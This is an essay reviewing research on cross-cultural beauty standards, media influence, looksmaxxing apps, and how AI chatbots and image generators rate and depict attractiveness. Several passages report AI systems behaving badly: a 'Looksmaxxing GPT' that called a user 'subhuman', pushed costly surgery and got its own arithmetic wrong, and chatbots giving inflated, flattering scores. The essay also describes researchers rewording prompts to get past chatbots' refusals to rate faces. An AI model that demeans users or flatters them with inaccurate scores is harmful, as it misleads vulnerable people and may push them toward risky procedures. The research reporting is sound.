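Kočnar, Saribay and Kleisner (2019) made a wider comparison in *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures*. They showed photographs of 120 Czech students to people in six European countries, including Turkey, and in Brazil, India, Cameroon and Namibia. Ratings were broadly similar everywhere, but Indians, Cameroonians and Namibians agreed with the Czechs less than most of the others. For men's faces, agreement with the Czechs rose with a country's score on the Human Development Index, the UN's measure of income, education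 and life expectancy. For women's faces, the trend was weaker and might be due to chance. But with only nine countries to compare with Czechia, nobody can tell whether development matters or whether Estonians and Swedes, for example, agree more because they see more faces like Czech ones.

A common objection to this research is that most raters are students, who are young and watch many of the same films and follow many of the same social media accounts wherever they live. Voegeli, Schoop and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance*, avoided relying on young students by recruiting 600 men and women aged 20 to 66 through local agencies in China, France, India, Japan and South Africa. Each rated women from all five countries on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of a country's women depended heavily on who was judging. South African faces averaged 43 from French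 women and 26 from Indian women, while French faces averaged 53 from Chinese women and 37 from South African women.

Only the French raters gave their own country's women the highest average score, so loyalty to one's own group does not explain these scores. The Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the French faces, and the South Africans preferred the Indian ones. Advertising full of European models might explain part of this pattern, but not the South Africans' preference. All five groups agreed that attractiveness declines with age.

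### People outside the reach of shared media

The best way to test whether shared media make people agree about beauty is to ask people who see little of those media, but few studies have done so. Coetzee and colleagues describe one in which Jones and Hill compared students in the United States, Brazil and Russia with Indian adults in Paraguay and Venezuela. The three student groups agreed closely with one another, and so did the two Indian groups. Correlations between the students and the Indians were much lower, and most were too weak to distinguish from chance.

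This is probably the strongest evidence against a single worldwide taste in faces. It is also evidence against each culture having a unique taste, because the two Indian groups agreed despite living in different countries. They may have agreed because they saw similar faces or lived similar lives.

Other results give more support to the idea of a common taste. Villagers in Senegal agreed with British raters to a significant degree, but they judged only 16 faces, all American. In another study, American students and the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian rainforest with little outside contact, rated the faces of American and Tsimane men. Within each group, raters tended to agree more about the American faces than the Tsimane ones, though the difference could be due to chance. If familiarity makes people agree, we would expect the Tsimane to agree more about Tsimane faces, which they knew far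 better.

### One rule, many averages

Averageness has the strongest evidence of wide appeal among the features that researchers have measured. An average face here means one with proportions close to the mean for its population, not one of middling attractiveness. In 1990 Langlois and Roggman blended photographs of faces into composites, which people found more attractive than most of the individual faces used to make them. Blending also smooths the skin and makes faces more symmetrical, but Kočnar and colleagues note that averageness still had an effect when later researchers controlled for both.

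Researchers can also measure averageness in unaltered photographs. Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues, in *Distinctiveness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, affect facial attractiveness*, marked 72 points on each of 1,550 faces from Brazil, Britain, Cameroon, Colombia, Czechia, India, Namibia, Romania, Turkey and Vietnam. They adjusted for differences in size, position and tilt, and calculated the mean position *m* of every point for each sex in each population. The distinctiveness of a face *x* is its distance from this mean face:

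$$d(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{72} \lVert x_i - m_i \rVert^2}$$

People of the opposite sex from the same population had rated each face. In all ten populations, faces further from the local mean tended to get lower ratings.

If people everywhere prefer faces close to their local average, they can still rank the same faces in opposite orders, because the average face differs from place to place. Suppose faces differ only in nose width, which averages 33 mm in one country and 39 mm in another (invented numbers). A woman with a 34 mm nose is 1 mm from the first average and 5 mm from the second, while a woman with a 38 mm nose is 5 mm from the first and 1 mm from the second. People in the first country will prefer the first woman, and people in the second country will prefer the second. Kant expected much the same result from his idea of an averaged figure.

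The rule helps to explain why people agree less across borders, because a person's idea of an average face depends on the faces they have seen. Kočnar and colleagues measured how far each Czech woman's face was from the Czech average, and found that this distance made no clear difference to how Indian, Cameroonian and Namibian men rated the women. Those men may well have been comparing the faces with an average of their own. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, also prefer average faces, and according to Kočnar and colleagues, experience of one's own population strengthens the preference.

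Nobody is sure why people like average faces. Some biologists think such faces are a sign of varied genes and therefore of good resistance to disease. If so, averageness and attractiveness should be genetically linked, but one genetic study, cited by Kočnar and colleagues, found no such link. A simpler possibility is that people like what looks familiar.

Studies also disagree about averageness. In *Facial attractiveness and preference of sexual dimorphism* (2021), Fiala, Třebický and colleagues studied 709 faces from Cameroon, Colombia, Czechia, Iran and Turkey, each rated by people from the same country, and did not find that averageness consistently predicted attractiveness. I give more weight to the larger sample of Kleisner and colleagues, but even their full model, which also included symmetry, masculinity or femininity, and how generously people in different countries rated faces,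 explained only a third of the variation in ratings. Some studies have found that the most attractive faces are not the most average ones.

### Symmetry, femininity, colour and weight

When Rhodes (2006) reviewed the evidence in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, researchers widely regarded symmetry, along with averageness and sex-typical features, as attractive in every culture. In more recent studies of unaltered photographs, Kleisner and colleagues found that symmetry had no effect of its own, and Kočnar and colleagues found none in any of their ten countries. Making a face lopsided almost always makes it unusual too, so earlier researchers may have attributed the appeal of averageness to symmetry. Many of the older experiments also used faces that the researchers had altered themselves, a problem Lee (2025) points out in *Further evidence that averageness and femininity rather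 than symmetry and masculinity*.

Men in most places prefer feminine faces in women. Kleisner and colleagues found this in all ten populations they studied, and Kočnar and colleagues found it everywhere they studied except India. But Fiala and colleagues found that women rated masculine-looking men as more attractive only in Czechia and Colombia, and Kočnar and colleagues found that women in five countries, including Sweden and Turkey, preferred men with somewhat feminine faces. *New attractiveness research reveals surprising preference for femininity in men's faces* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which culture and sexual orientation both influenced how much femininity people liked, but no group showed much liking for masculine faces in men.

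Fiala and colleagues report that people in many populations rate lighter-skinned women as more attractive than darker-skinned women of the same population, but that the results for some dark-skinned populations are less clear. These ratings don't show why people have this preference, which could come from the history of slavery, colonial rule and class rather than from biology.

Eye colour seems to matter only in a few places. Portuguese women preferred blue-eyed men, and Turkish men preferred blue-eyed women. Blue eyes are uncommon in both countries, but rarity alone can't explain these preferences, because Swedes and Estonians showed no special liking for brown eyes.

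Tastes in body weight have differed greatly. In parts of Mauritania, families have traditionally fed girls large amounts of milk and porridge before marriage because people there admired fat women, while a Parisian fashion agency might reject the same women. But men and women within a society usually agree. In *The relationship of female physical attractiveness to body fatness*, researchers asked people in nine populations, from Britain to Nigeria, to rate 21 images of women's bodies. The women's average rating of an image predicted the men's almost perfectly. These were averages, so individual men could still have had very different tastes.

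### Are women's faces more attractive than men's?

Wassiliwizky and colleagues tested the idea, common in many countries, that women are the fairer sex. They combined 52 earlier studies in which about 28,500 people from 76 countries gave about 1.5 million ratings of about 17,000 faces. On average, the raters scored women's faces as more attractive than men's. *Women’s Faces Are Rated More Attractive than Men’s Worldwide* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2026) calls this difference the "gender attractiveness gap".

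The gap between ratings of female and male faces was widest when women were judging. Men and women gave male faces similarly low scores, but women rated female faces higher than men did. The gap disappeared when people rated themselves. Petrova (2026), in *Both men and women rate female faces as more attractive*, reports that differences in the shape of men's and women's faces explained about a third of the gap among female raters and nearly half among male raters. The researchers suggest that social norms may account for some of the rest, since many societies teach girls to pay attention to looks and perhaps to admire one another's.

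Smithsonian magazine's *People Across Cultures Find Women's Faces to Be More Attractive Than Men's* reports that the gap between ratings of women's and men's faces was also narrower for elderly people and people of African descent. According to Petrova, men rated Black women and Black men about equally. Women rated Black women's faces higher, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for facial shape, which may differ less between the sexes in some African populations.

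The biologist Karel Kleisner, a co-author of the paper, has criticised the work for a "lack of sensitivity to the specific aesthetics of African beauty", according to Smithsonian magazine. An analysis that pools 52 studies is limited to the faces and questions that earlier researchers chose, and most of those researchers did not set out to learn what Africans admire.

A difference between averages is also a poor guide to individuals. *The Perception of Male Beauty* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2026) reports that a small group of men get exceptionally high ratings, even though men score lower on average. Wassiliwizky also questions what raters mean by "attractive". Heterosexual women give other women high scores, so many of them are probably not reporting sexual desire. Psychologists who have used such scores to study how people choose partners may have been measuring something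 closer to admiration.

### What a photograph leaves out

In most of this research, the people in the pictures look straight at the camera with a neutral expression, and the researchers have removed jewellery, make-up and often everything below the neck. This lets them compare faces fairly, but removes much of what people respond to when they meet. *Facial attractiveness* reports that judges agree more about photographs than about videos, so the usual method probably overstates how similar people's tastes are in daily life.

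Knowing someone also affects how we judge their looks. Coetzee and colleagues noticed that raters gave higher scores to people they knew, and excluded those ratings because they wanted to study responses to faces alone. Outside a laboratory, people mostly judge the looks of colleagues, neighbours and relatives, and each of us knows different people.

Langlois and colleagues left out studies that compared disfigured faces with other faces, as well as studies of bodies and grooming. Their conclusion therefore doesn't show how far people in different societies would agree about the woman with the scar. It also doesn't cover the ways people deliberately change their looks, where customs differ most visibly.

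The Aka, for example, cut their teeth to points, and a man with an average face may still be rejected as a suitor because he has left his teeth square. Averageness could help to keep the custom going, since pointed teeth look ordinary where most adults have them, but it can't explain why people began cutting healthy teeth. Raters in Prague or Pretoria would not see the difference in a standard research photograph, because the sitter's mouth is closed.

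## When a preference becomes an ideal people feel bound to meet

Face ratings measure preferences. A beauty ideal adds the belief that people ought to meet it, which shows in how others react when somebody falls short. Few people who prefer tall men blame a short man for his height, but many say that a man who has put on weight has "let himself go".

Someone can also feel bound by an ideal without having the matching preference. A woman may shave her legs every week because she would be embarrassed not to, even though hair on other women's legs doesn't bother her.

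### Beauty as an ethical ideal

The British philosopher Heather Widdows argues in *Perfect Me* (2018) that beauty has become an ethical ideal, by which people judge themselves good or bad. She told the magazine Guernica that it works this way because people value it and measure themselves against it, whether or not it deserves that role. Her evidence, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that people treat failures of beauty as failures of character, for example by associating fatness with laziness and slimness with discipline.

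People who blame others in this way assume that anyone can change their body if they work at it. Widdows therefore thinks new techniques make the ideal more demanding. Elizabeth I could put white lead on her face and hide her neck behind a high collar, but she could do little else about ageing. A woman of sixty can now have Botox, and in some circles her friends may wonder why she hasn't.

Widdows identifies four features of the ideal: thinness, firmness, smoothness and youth. Each allows some variation. Thinness includes "thin with curves", and smoothness covers hairlessness, even skin and small pores. She is fairly sure her own mother didn't know that large pores were a flaw. Widdows also thinks people increasingly identify themselves with their bodies. In an interview with the University of Birmingham, she said this includes the body as it is now, the body they are in the process of changing,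 and the perfect body they imagine, which is the "perfect me" of the title. Even an unpleasant diet can therefore feel like a way to become a better person.

As more people alter their bodies, the minimum standard of appearance rises for everyone else. For example, parents arrange cosmetic dentistry to make their children's teeth look normal, though it can hurt and they pay little attention to the child's consent. An American puzzled by the pointed teeth of the Aka might compare them to braces.

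Widdows told the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2019) that seeing an altered body as natural is new. She said a Chinese woman with bound feet or a Victorian in a tight corset may have thought the result perfect, but could never have thought it natural. This contrast between past and present is probably too sharp. Where most respectable women had bound feet, natural feet must have looked odd, and people today know that smooth legs come from razors and wax.

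### Whose ideal, and whose choice

Widdows also claims that the ideal is becoming global and is not simply a Western ideal that has spread. In her view, no racial group is good enough without "help". She says the favoured skin is bronzed or coffee-coloured, so pale people tan and dark-skinned people use lightening creams. Poor women can't afford surgery, but she takes their dieting and use of cheap creams as evidence that they aspire to the same ideal.

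In *Perfect Me*, a review of Widdows's book, Weiser (2019) thinks the ideal Widdows describes is that of white, middle-class women with money for gyms and cosmetics. She doubts that it applies to poor women, disabled women or women of colour whose own ideals differ. Buying a skin-lightening cream is weak evidence of a shared ideal, because the buyer may want a job or a husband in a town where people favour lighter skin, and may have no interest in being firm or thin.

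Local ideals have also persisted in some places. *Influence of aesthetic beauty models on body image in indigenous communities*, a review of research in Latin America, reports that among the Qom of Argentina, older women in particular still tend to see an overweight figure as healthy. Younger Qom women choose thinner figures, which suggests that the ideal is changing, although seeing a figure as healthy isn't quite the same as finding it beautiful. *Sociocultural drivers of body image and eating disorder risk* found that women in three rural Nicaraguan villages had similar ideals of weight but not of shape. Creole women in one village wanted curvier figures than Mestizo women in another, but their own bodies were also curvier.

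Widdows can reply that she claimed only that the range of acceptable bodies is narrowing, not that there is a single blueprint. But a wide range is easy to call global because it rules out so little. To test her claim, researchers would need to measure the range in the same places perhaps every ten years, and ask people what they feel they must do as well as what they like.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that an ethical ideal ought to imply duties, and Widdows's book doesn't make clear what they are. Women can't have a duty to be as beautiful as possible, since people also criticise women for caring too much about their looks. The reviewer suggests a duty to reach a minimum standard, with beauty as one value among several. This fits Widdows's examples best, because most of them concern what people do to look normal or "good enough".

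Other critics defend choice. Kathy Davis and Meredith Jones, cited in Widdows's *No Duty to Resist* (2022), object to feminist writing that treats women who have cosmetic surgery as dupes. Widdows agrees that these women are not deluded. Good looks bring rewards, and she cites an estimate that good-looking men earn 17% more than bad-looking men, with a gap of 12% among women. Much beauty work is also pleasant or sociable, as when a mother braids her daughter's hair. Widdows claims that people choose how far to conform to the ideal, but not the ideal itself. Weiser expects readers who want more autonomy for women to find this the most objectionable part of the book, but it is compatible with a good deal of freedom, because deciding how far to conform is still a real choice.

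Frazier argues that beauty work can also defy an ideal, and gives the example of fat people who deliberately wear unflattering clothes. Widdows is sceptical of campaigns like the one in which students at Essex University encouraged women to grow their body hair for a month. The press pictured bodies that were still young, thin and firm, so she thinks the campaign may have strengthened the rest of the ideal. Her criticism applies less to Frazier's example, because those people reject thinness itself.

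Widdows denies that individual women have a duty to resist beauty ideals. A woman who stops dyeing her hair does so visibly and bears the consequences alone. The Chinese societies against foot-binding faced the same difficulty, and they dealt with it by having many families promise at the same time to give up the practice.

### Television in Fiji

If ideals are converging, television and films are an obvious possible cause. Almost everyone in rich countries has watched them since childhood, so researchers have looked for places where television arrived late.

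Fijians traditionally admired large bodies, and relatives worried when someone lost weight or ate little. By the mid-1990s, only one case of anorexia had been reported in the country. Television reached the province of Nadroga in 1995. Within a month, a team led by the Harvard psychiatrist Anne Becker surveyed 63 ethnic Fijian girls at two secondary schools, and in 1998 it surveyed 65 girls in the same school years. Both groups were about 17 years old, and their average body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was similar, at 24.5 in 1995 and 24.9 in 1998.

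| | 1995 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a questionnaire about disordered eating | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| Made themselves vomit to control their weight | 0% | 11.3% |
| Binge eating | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Television at home | 41.3% | 70.8% |

The results, published in 2002, are striking, but the numbers are small. The 11.3% who vomited were seven girls, and the fall in binge eating could easily be chance. In 1998, 74% of the girls also said they felt too big or fat at least sometimes, but the team had not asked this in 1995.

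The design can't show that television caused the change. Becker's team surveyed different girls each time and had no comparison group in a province without television. Fiji was also moving from subsistence farming to paid work, which could have changed girls' ambitions and their eating. The best evidence for television's role comes from interviews with 30 of the girls in 1998, of whom 77% said it had influenced how they felt about their bodies. The interviewers asked about television directly, though, which may have encouraged that answer. *Television, disordered eating, and young women in Fiji* (2004) discusses the interviews in the context of rapid social and economic change. Of the girls interviewed, 40% said they wanted to eat less or lose weight partly because it would help them get a job or be more useful at home. They seem to have seen slimness as part of a whole way of life shown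 on television.

A larger survey suggests that friends pass the ideal on. Becker, Fay and colleagues (2011), in *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji*, used answers that 523 girls from 12 schools gave in 2007. How often a girl watched television did not predict disordered eating after the researchers adjusted for her weight, her other contact with Western culture and similar factors. The number of her friends and schoolmates who had a television or video player at home did predict it. Girls who reported more had higher odds of scoring in the worst quarter (odds ratio 1.60, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.23). The girls were surveyed only once, so this study can't establish a cause either, but one would expect this result if the demand to be thin came mainly from other girls.

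### Television in Nicaragua

The villages around Pearl Lagoon, on Nicaragua's Caribbean coast, allow a better test. The government has been extending the electricity grid through the area, so some villages have television while others nearby, where people farm and fish in much the same way, do not. Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues compared seven of these villages in *Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness*. People in one village had watched an average of 0.4 hours of television in the week before they were tested, compared with 15.4 hours in another.

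Participants scored photographs of 50 women from 1 to 5. The women's BMIs ranged from 11 to 42, and the researchers had hidden their faces. For each participant, the researchers then fitted a curve to the scores:

$$A(x) = b_0 + b_1x + b_2x^2 + b_3x^3$$

Here *x* is a woman's BMI and *A* is how attractive the participant would find her. The participant's ideal BMI is at the top of the curve, where the slope $b_1 + 2b_2x + 3b_3x^2$ is zero and the curve turns downwards. The cubic term lets the curve rise steeply and fall slowly. This shape is needed to fit the ratings, because people usually score emaciated women far lower than somewhat heavy ones. Some villagers' scores kept rising with weight, and the researchers set their ideal BMI at 40.

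Among the 299 people in the analysis, those who watched more television preferred slimmer and curvier women, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. Wealth is an unlikely explanation. Of the two villages where most people were Miskitu, an indigenous people, the one with much more television had the lower average income ($373 a year compared with $498). But its people had nearly twice as much schooling, so the comparison still depends on statistical adjustment. Hunger doesn't seem to explain the result either. *Nutritional status and the influence of TV consumption on female body size* examined 112 people in three of the villages and found no likely link between how well they ate and the figures they preferred.

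People who already liked slim women might still have chosen to watch more television, so Boothroyd and colleagues followed one village for three years. They found that some participants' tastes moved towards slimmer figures as they watched more. In two places with little media, they also ran an experiment in which people saw pictures of fashion models and adjusted a woman's body on a computer screen. Seeing the models changed the size that participants preferred. The experiment is the clearest evidence of a cause, because the researchers controlled what people saw, but it doesn't show how long the change would last.

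People could come to prefer thin bodies in two ways. They tend to like the kind of body they have recently seen often, much as they like faces close to the average of those they know. They also learn to associate thinness with the rich and successful characters who have it. Only the association with success gives people a reason to feel that they ought to be thin.

Lynda Boothroyd told Medical Xpress (2019) that if anything is universal about attraction, it is how flexible it is. That goes beyond her team's evidence, which covers tastes in women's weight and shape. Tastes in faces may be less flexible. Even a modest change in taste could matter. Young (2020) points out that in one village with television the favourite BMI was 22.5. That is a healthy weight, but a woman with that BMI who lost a stone (6.4 kg) in a bad fishing season would be near the bottom of the healthy range.

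The Nicaraguan participants judged photographs of strangers, so their results show that media can change a preference. The girls in Becker's study talked about how they saw their own bodies and what they did to change them. Their accounts come much closer to describing an ideal, but the evidence that television caused it is weaker. Neither project followed the same people over time to see whether a new preference became a demand they made on themselves.

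### The ideal as a score

Widdows told Guernica in an interview that men were not yet under a global ideal, because there were more acceptable ways to be a man. Many of the newest beauty services are for men. They are part of "looksmaxxing", the effort to make oneself as attractive as possible, through anything from skincare to surgery. Looksmaxxing grew out of forums for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate.

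A typical face-rating app asks for a selfie and returns an overall score and scores for separate features. The features listed by *Face Rating*, an app on the App Store, include hairline, jawline definition, cheekbones, skin tone and the projection of the upper jaw. A writer for NewBeauty tried one such app and got 8.6 for what it called her "defining asset", which "reads as trustworthy and approachable". Her overall score was low, partly because her hairline got 5.2. The results included a caveat that attractiveness also depends on expression and movement, which a still photo can't capture.

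The apps also supply a goal. Marie Claire UK's *I Lost Myself in the Process* describes the usual one for men as a chiselled jaw, downward-sloping "hunter eyes", a muscular body and a full head of hair. One app in the App Store has the subtitle "Chad Jaw Maxxing", where "Chad" is the incels' name for a man women find irresistible. Facebloom, which promotes this kind of software, recommends apps that redraw the user's own face as a "10/10", because the picture gives him "a concrete target". The scale from 1 to 10 doesn't mark any score as good enough. Widdows's three bodies are all present in the face that scored 6, the programme of improvement and the perfect version on the screen.

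The look a man aims for may not be the one women prefer. In five of the ten countries studied by Kočnar and colleagues, women preferred men with somewhat feminine faces. A young man who wants a heavier jaw may be trying to satisfy other men on a forum. Dazed reported on a looksmaxxing chat group whose members score one another's faces and hold contests to see who looks better.

In 2025 OpenAI's own store featured a "Looksmaxxing GPT", a customised version of ChatGPT, sixth in its list of lifestyle tools. Molly White, who writes about technology, tested it. It rated photos on the PSL scale, named after three incel communities, and placed one face in a tier called "subhuman", at 2.5 to 3.0. It recommended jaw implants and other surgery, listing prices of up to $100,000 and the points each operation would supposedly add. It predicted that jaw surgery would add 2 points and could turn a "subhuman"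 into "a 7+", although adding 2 points to a score of 3 gives only 5. It is unclear whether OpenAI later removed the tool.

### Documented and feared harm

Nobody seems to know how many teenagers use these services. The developer of Umax, one of the most popular apps, told Fortune (2024) that 90% of its users were males aged 16 to 45, which doesn't show how many were teenagers. Some apps carry an adult rating, but The Korea Times notes that they may not check ages carefully. Bravender, a specialist in adolescent medicine, told Michigan Medicine that looksmaxxing stands out for how many adolescent boys and young men it has drawn in.

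Some looksmaxxing practices are clearly risky. *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* (Behounek, 2026) mentions growth hormones and "bone smashing", in which people hit their own faces with hard objects to reshape the bones. There is no evidence that bone smashing improves anyone's looks, and repeated blows to the face can cause serious injury. Jaw implants can damage nerves, a warning that appeared even in the Looksmaxxing GPT's responses.

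As of August 2026, no direct research had shown that scores from apps cause eating disorders or other dangerous behaviour, or that abusers use them, but psychologists have reasonable fears about both. The Australian Psychological Society's *APS in the Sunday Telegraph* reports psychologists' warnings of a "slippery slope" to eating disorders, cosmetic surgery and steroids. The psychologist Dawn Branley-Bell, whose views The Korea Times summarises, fears that an anxious teenager will treat a 4 from a machine as a scientific finding, whereas the same remark from a classmate would be one person's opinion. She also worries that abusive partners could use low scores to humiliate people.

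The television studies make it plausible that pictures of ideal faces change what users find attractive, but they offer limited guidance on the effect of being scored, because the Fijian girls who watched television did not receive scores for their own looks. Boys who already dislike their looks may be more likely to download the apps, so a survey that found more distress among users would not show that the apps caused it. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning adult volunteers to receive either a score or ordinary grooming advice and following them for some months.

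Users often report benefits. Ali, a 21-year-old member of the group Dazed visited, said everyone had treated him better since he changed his looks, "even your family". He may be right, but the earlier photo he showed the reporter was of a boy, so some of the change in his looks came from growing up.

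## What AI models treat as attractive

Face-rating apps are built to give scores, but general assistants sometimes refuse. When Grandas and colleagues ran pilot tests for their study of four assistants, one reply began, "I can't provide attractiveness ratings of people's faces." To prevent refusals, the researchers added a system prompt, an instruction that a model receives before the user's message. It described the task as rating faces "on standard psychological scales" and told the model to respond only with a number. With this prompt, the assistants refused only 10 of 6,324 requests. All 10 refusals came from Claude and involved the same three faces.

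Robin Kramer, who tested ChatGPT in 2025, also reworded the request to avoid refusals. Because published scores come from prompts written to get a number, they don't show how often an ordinary user would get one.

### Generous scores in the usual order

Grandas and colleagues used 102 photographs from a public collection made in London, all showing people facing the camera with a neutral expression in the same lighting. A total of 2,513 people had already rated the photographs from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). The researchers asked each model to rate the faces on the same scale, one at a time and with no memory of the others. A model can score the same photo differently each time, so they repeated the whole set and averaged the results. The averages became stable after 6 rounds each for Claude and GPT, 9 for Gemini and 41 for Grok.

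| Rater | Average score | Correlation with the human consensus | Consistency from round to round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Individual people | 3.02 | 0.59 | not measured |

All four models rated the faces much higher than people did. None ever gave a 1, and only Grok ever gave a 7. But Grok's ranking of the faces matched the human consensus about as closely as a typical person's does, and the other three models' rankings matched it more closely.

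The models had an advantage because their scores were averaged over several rounds, which reduces noise, while each person rated each face only once. Someone who uploads a selfie also usually asks for a score only once. By a rough calculation from the consistency figures, a single score from Claude or GPT would correlate with the consensus at about 0.68, and one from Grok at about 0.34. This may help explain why Kramer, who used single answers, found that people agreed with one another more than ChatGPT agreed with them.

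A model can give people flattering scores and still rank them as other people do. Suppose that people's average ratings of five women are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and that a model's score is always 3.3 plus 0.4 times the human average. The model then gives the women 4.1, 4.3, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.9. The woman people rated 2.5 sees only her own score, 4.3. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, she will probably conclude that she is slightly better looking than average, but the model has ranked her fourth out of five, as people did.

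The order could still help someone choose a profile picture, since they need to know which photo is best but don't need realistic scores. However, the study compared photos of different people. Photos of one person differ less, so the models may not rank them as accurately.

Grandas and colleagues offer three explanations for the models' generous scores, none of which they tested. Developers may have trained the models to be agreeable. Safety measures may discourage low scores, though this wouldn't explain why three models also avoided the top score. Or the models may be comparing these sharp, well-lit portraits with web pictures of mixed quality. If so, the same people should score lower in bad snapshots, which would be easy to check.

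Specialised services also seem to score faces generously. In a 2024 study that Grandas and colleagues describe, five face-rating websites all gave higher scores than surgeons in training did, though both ranked the faces similarly. All the faces were computer-generated images of white women.

### Smaller gaps between groups

People rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, after the researchers adjusted for age and ethnicity. For the models, the gap was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The models' narrower range of ratings could explain some of this. In the example above, it would shrink a gap of 0.65 to 0.26 without the model being any fairer to men. But a narrower range should also shrink the effect of age, and the ratings from GPT, Claude and Gemini fell with age about as steeply as people's did, by roughly 0.04 points a year. Grandas and colleagues suggest that developers' training may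 have reduced differences by sex and ethnicity, which are socially sensitive, but not differences by age.

All four models also rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points higher, relative to white faces, than people did. Gemini rated West Asian faces 0.70 points lower than white faces, close to the human gap of 0.61, while the other three models had smaller gaps. Only about ten of the faces were West Asian, so these gaps may reflect those individuals more than the group.

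The study can't show whether a model's scores suit a particular culture. Two-thirds of the faces were white, and nobody had recorded the raters' ethnicity or cultural background. Japanese and American panels disagreed considerably about the same faces, so a model that matches these raters' consensus might match opinion in Osaka much less well. Asking a second chatbot wouldn't help much, because the models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.86.

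The researchers' employer sells beauty advice, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free chatbots are inaccurate. But the researchers registered their questions and analysis plan before collecting the models' ratings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may score faces differently.

### The default person

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested whom two commercial image generators draw by default. Each generator made 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts: "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". Face-analysis software classified 96% of the 3,200 people as white. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 94% of the time, and GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71% of the time. The gender of the people GPT drew depended heavily on the wording, since "a human being" produced a man in 99% of its pictures and "someone"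 produced a woman in 73%. The average person looked about 27 in Gemini's pictures and 32 in GPT's.

Two generators from different companies are unlikely to both default to young white adults by accident, although software can misjudge a generated face and the skin tones of Gemini's people varied more than the word "white" suggests. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested open models and found something similar for nationality. Pictures from prompts that named no country closely resembled pictures from prompts that named the United States.

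The default person in AI-generated images is also good-looking. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Most prompts asked for a person of a given sex, occupation and ethnicity or nationality, such as a Nigerian pharmacist or a German cook, and none mentioned looks. The researchers then had 550 American adults rate a sample of the images, mixed with photographs of real people, for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

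The researchers also used software that predicts attractiveness ratings. It scored 23% of the generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts asking for women, above the median professional fashion model. The software gave lower scores to faces from newer generators, but human raters disagreed. In their ratings, Midjourney's advantage over photographs grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8, while OpenAI's fell only slightly, from 2.06 to 1.81.

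Generated people may be good-looking because advertising and celebrity pictures are common on the web, and because developers adjust their generators towards pictures that users like. Averageness may also contribute, since a generator that draws typical faces could make everyone look attractive even if nobody had trained it to. Alvero and colleagues couldn't separate these causes because companies change several things at once between versions.

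### Who gets the best-looking faces

Alvero and colleagues used three programs to rank faces by attractiveness. The faces were generated from prompts with 14 ethnic and national labels. One program, trained on ratings by people in China, ranked white faces first, while another ranked Korean faces first. But all three ranked the faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people in the bottom three places, with Nigerians last.

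The obvious objection is that the software itself may be prejudiced. To deal with this, the researchers compared generated faces with photographs of people from the same group. Let *G* be the average score of the generated faces and *P* the average score of the photographs, for white people (*W*) and Black people (*B*). They calculated

$$(G_W - P_W) - (G_B - P_B)$$

If a program adds half a point to every white face, it raises *G* and *P* for white people equally, so the half point cancels out. The result would be zero if the generators improved both groups' looks by the same amount. It was 0.73, 0.69 and 0.45 standard deviations for the three programs, so the generators improved white people's looks more. This method rules out a uniform bonus for white faces as the explanation, but it wouldn't remove a bias that affected only generated faces.

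This need not contradict the finding that chatbots gave Black faces relatively high ratings, because the two studies tested different systems on different tasks. Companies may also be more alert to prejudice in chatbot ratings than in generated pictures. A chatbot that gave Black users lower scores would soon embarrass its maker. A racial ranking in generated pictures is harder to notice, because each user sees only a few pictures and all the people in them may look attractive.

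Pictures like these can affect how people judge real faces. In a second experiment, Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess job applicants. One group saw some applications with generated faces, a second saw only unaltered photographs of real people, and a third saw photographs retouched to match the effect of a popular beauty app. All three groups also assessed the same 12 real candidates, with the same written qualifications. The group that had seen generated faces chose 72.5% of these candidates for interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that had seen only unaltered photographs, and rated them as slightly less trustworthy. The third group judged them much as the second group did.

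The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen generated faces with unusually high ratings, averaging 5.75 out of 7. Ordinary generated faces might have less effect, or none. The faces' attractiveness may also not have caused the change, because the generated faces differed from the photographs in other ways, including their polish and ethnic mix.

### What happens to features called ugly

For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 list positive, negative and neutral descriptions of people's features. The negative ones included "a wide nose" and "frizzy hair". From these lists they built 1,496 short prompts about men, women and non-binary people, and had a language model expand each prompt into a longer description. Two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, then made 5,984 pictures from the short prompts and the longer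 descriptions.

Sixty women living in Britain then rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three women judging each one. Of these pictures, 86.5% showed people with skin in the three lightest of six categories, and 74% showed people who looked between 18 and 34. The prompts may have raised the share of light-skinned people, because some asked for blue, green or grey eyes, which are most common in that group. Balestrio's simpler prompts avoid this problem, and their results still leaned towards white people.

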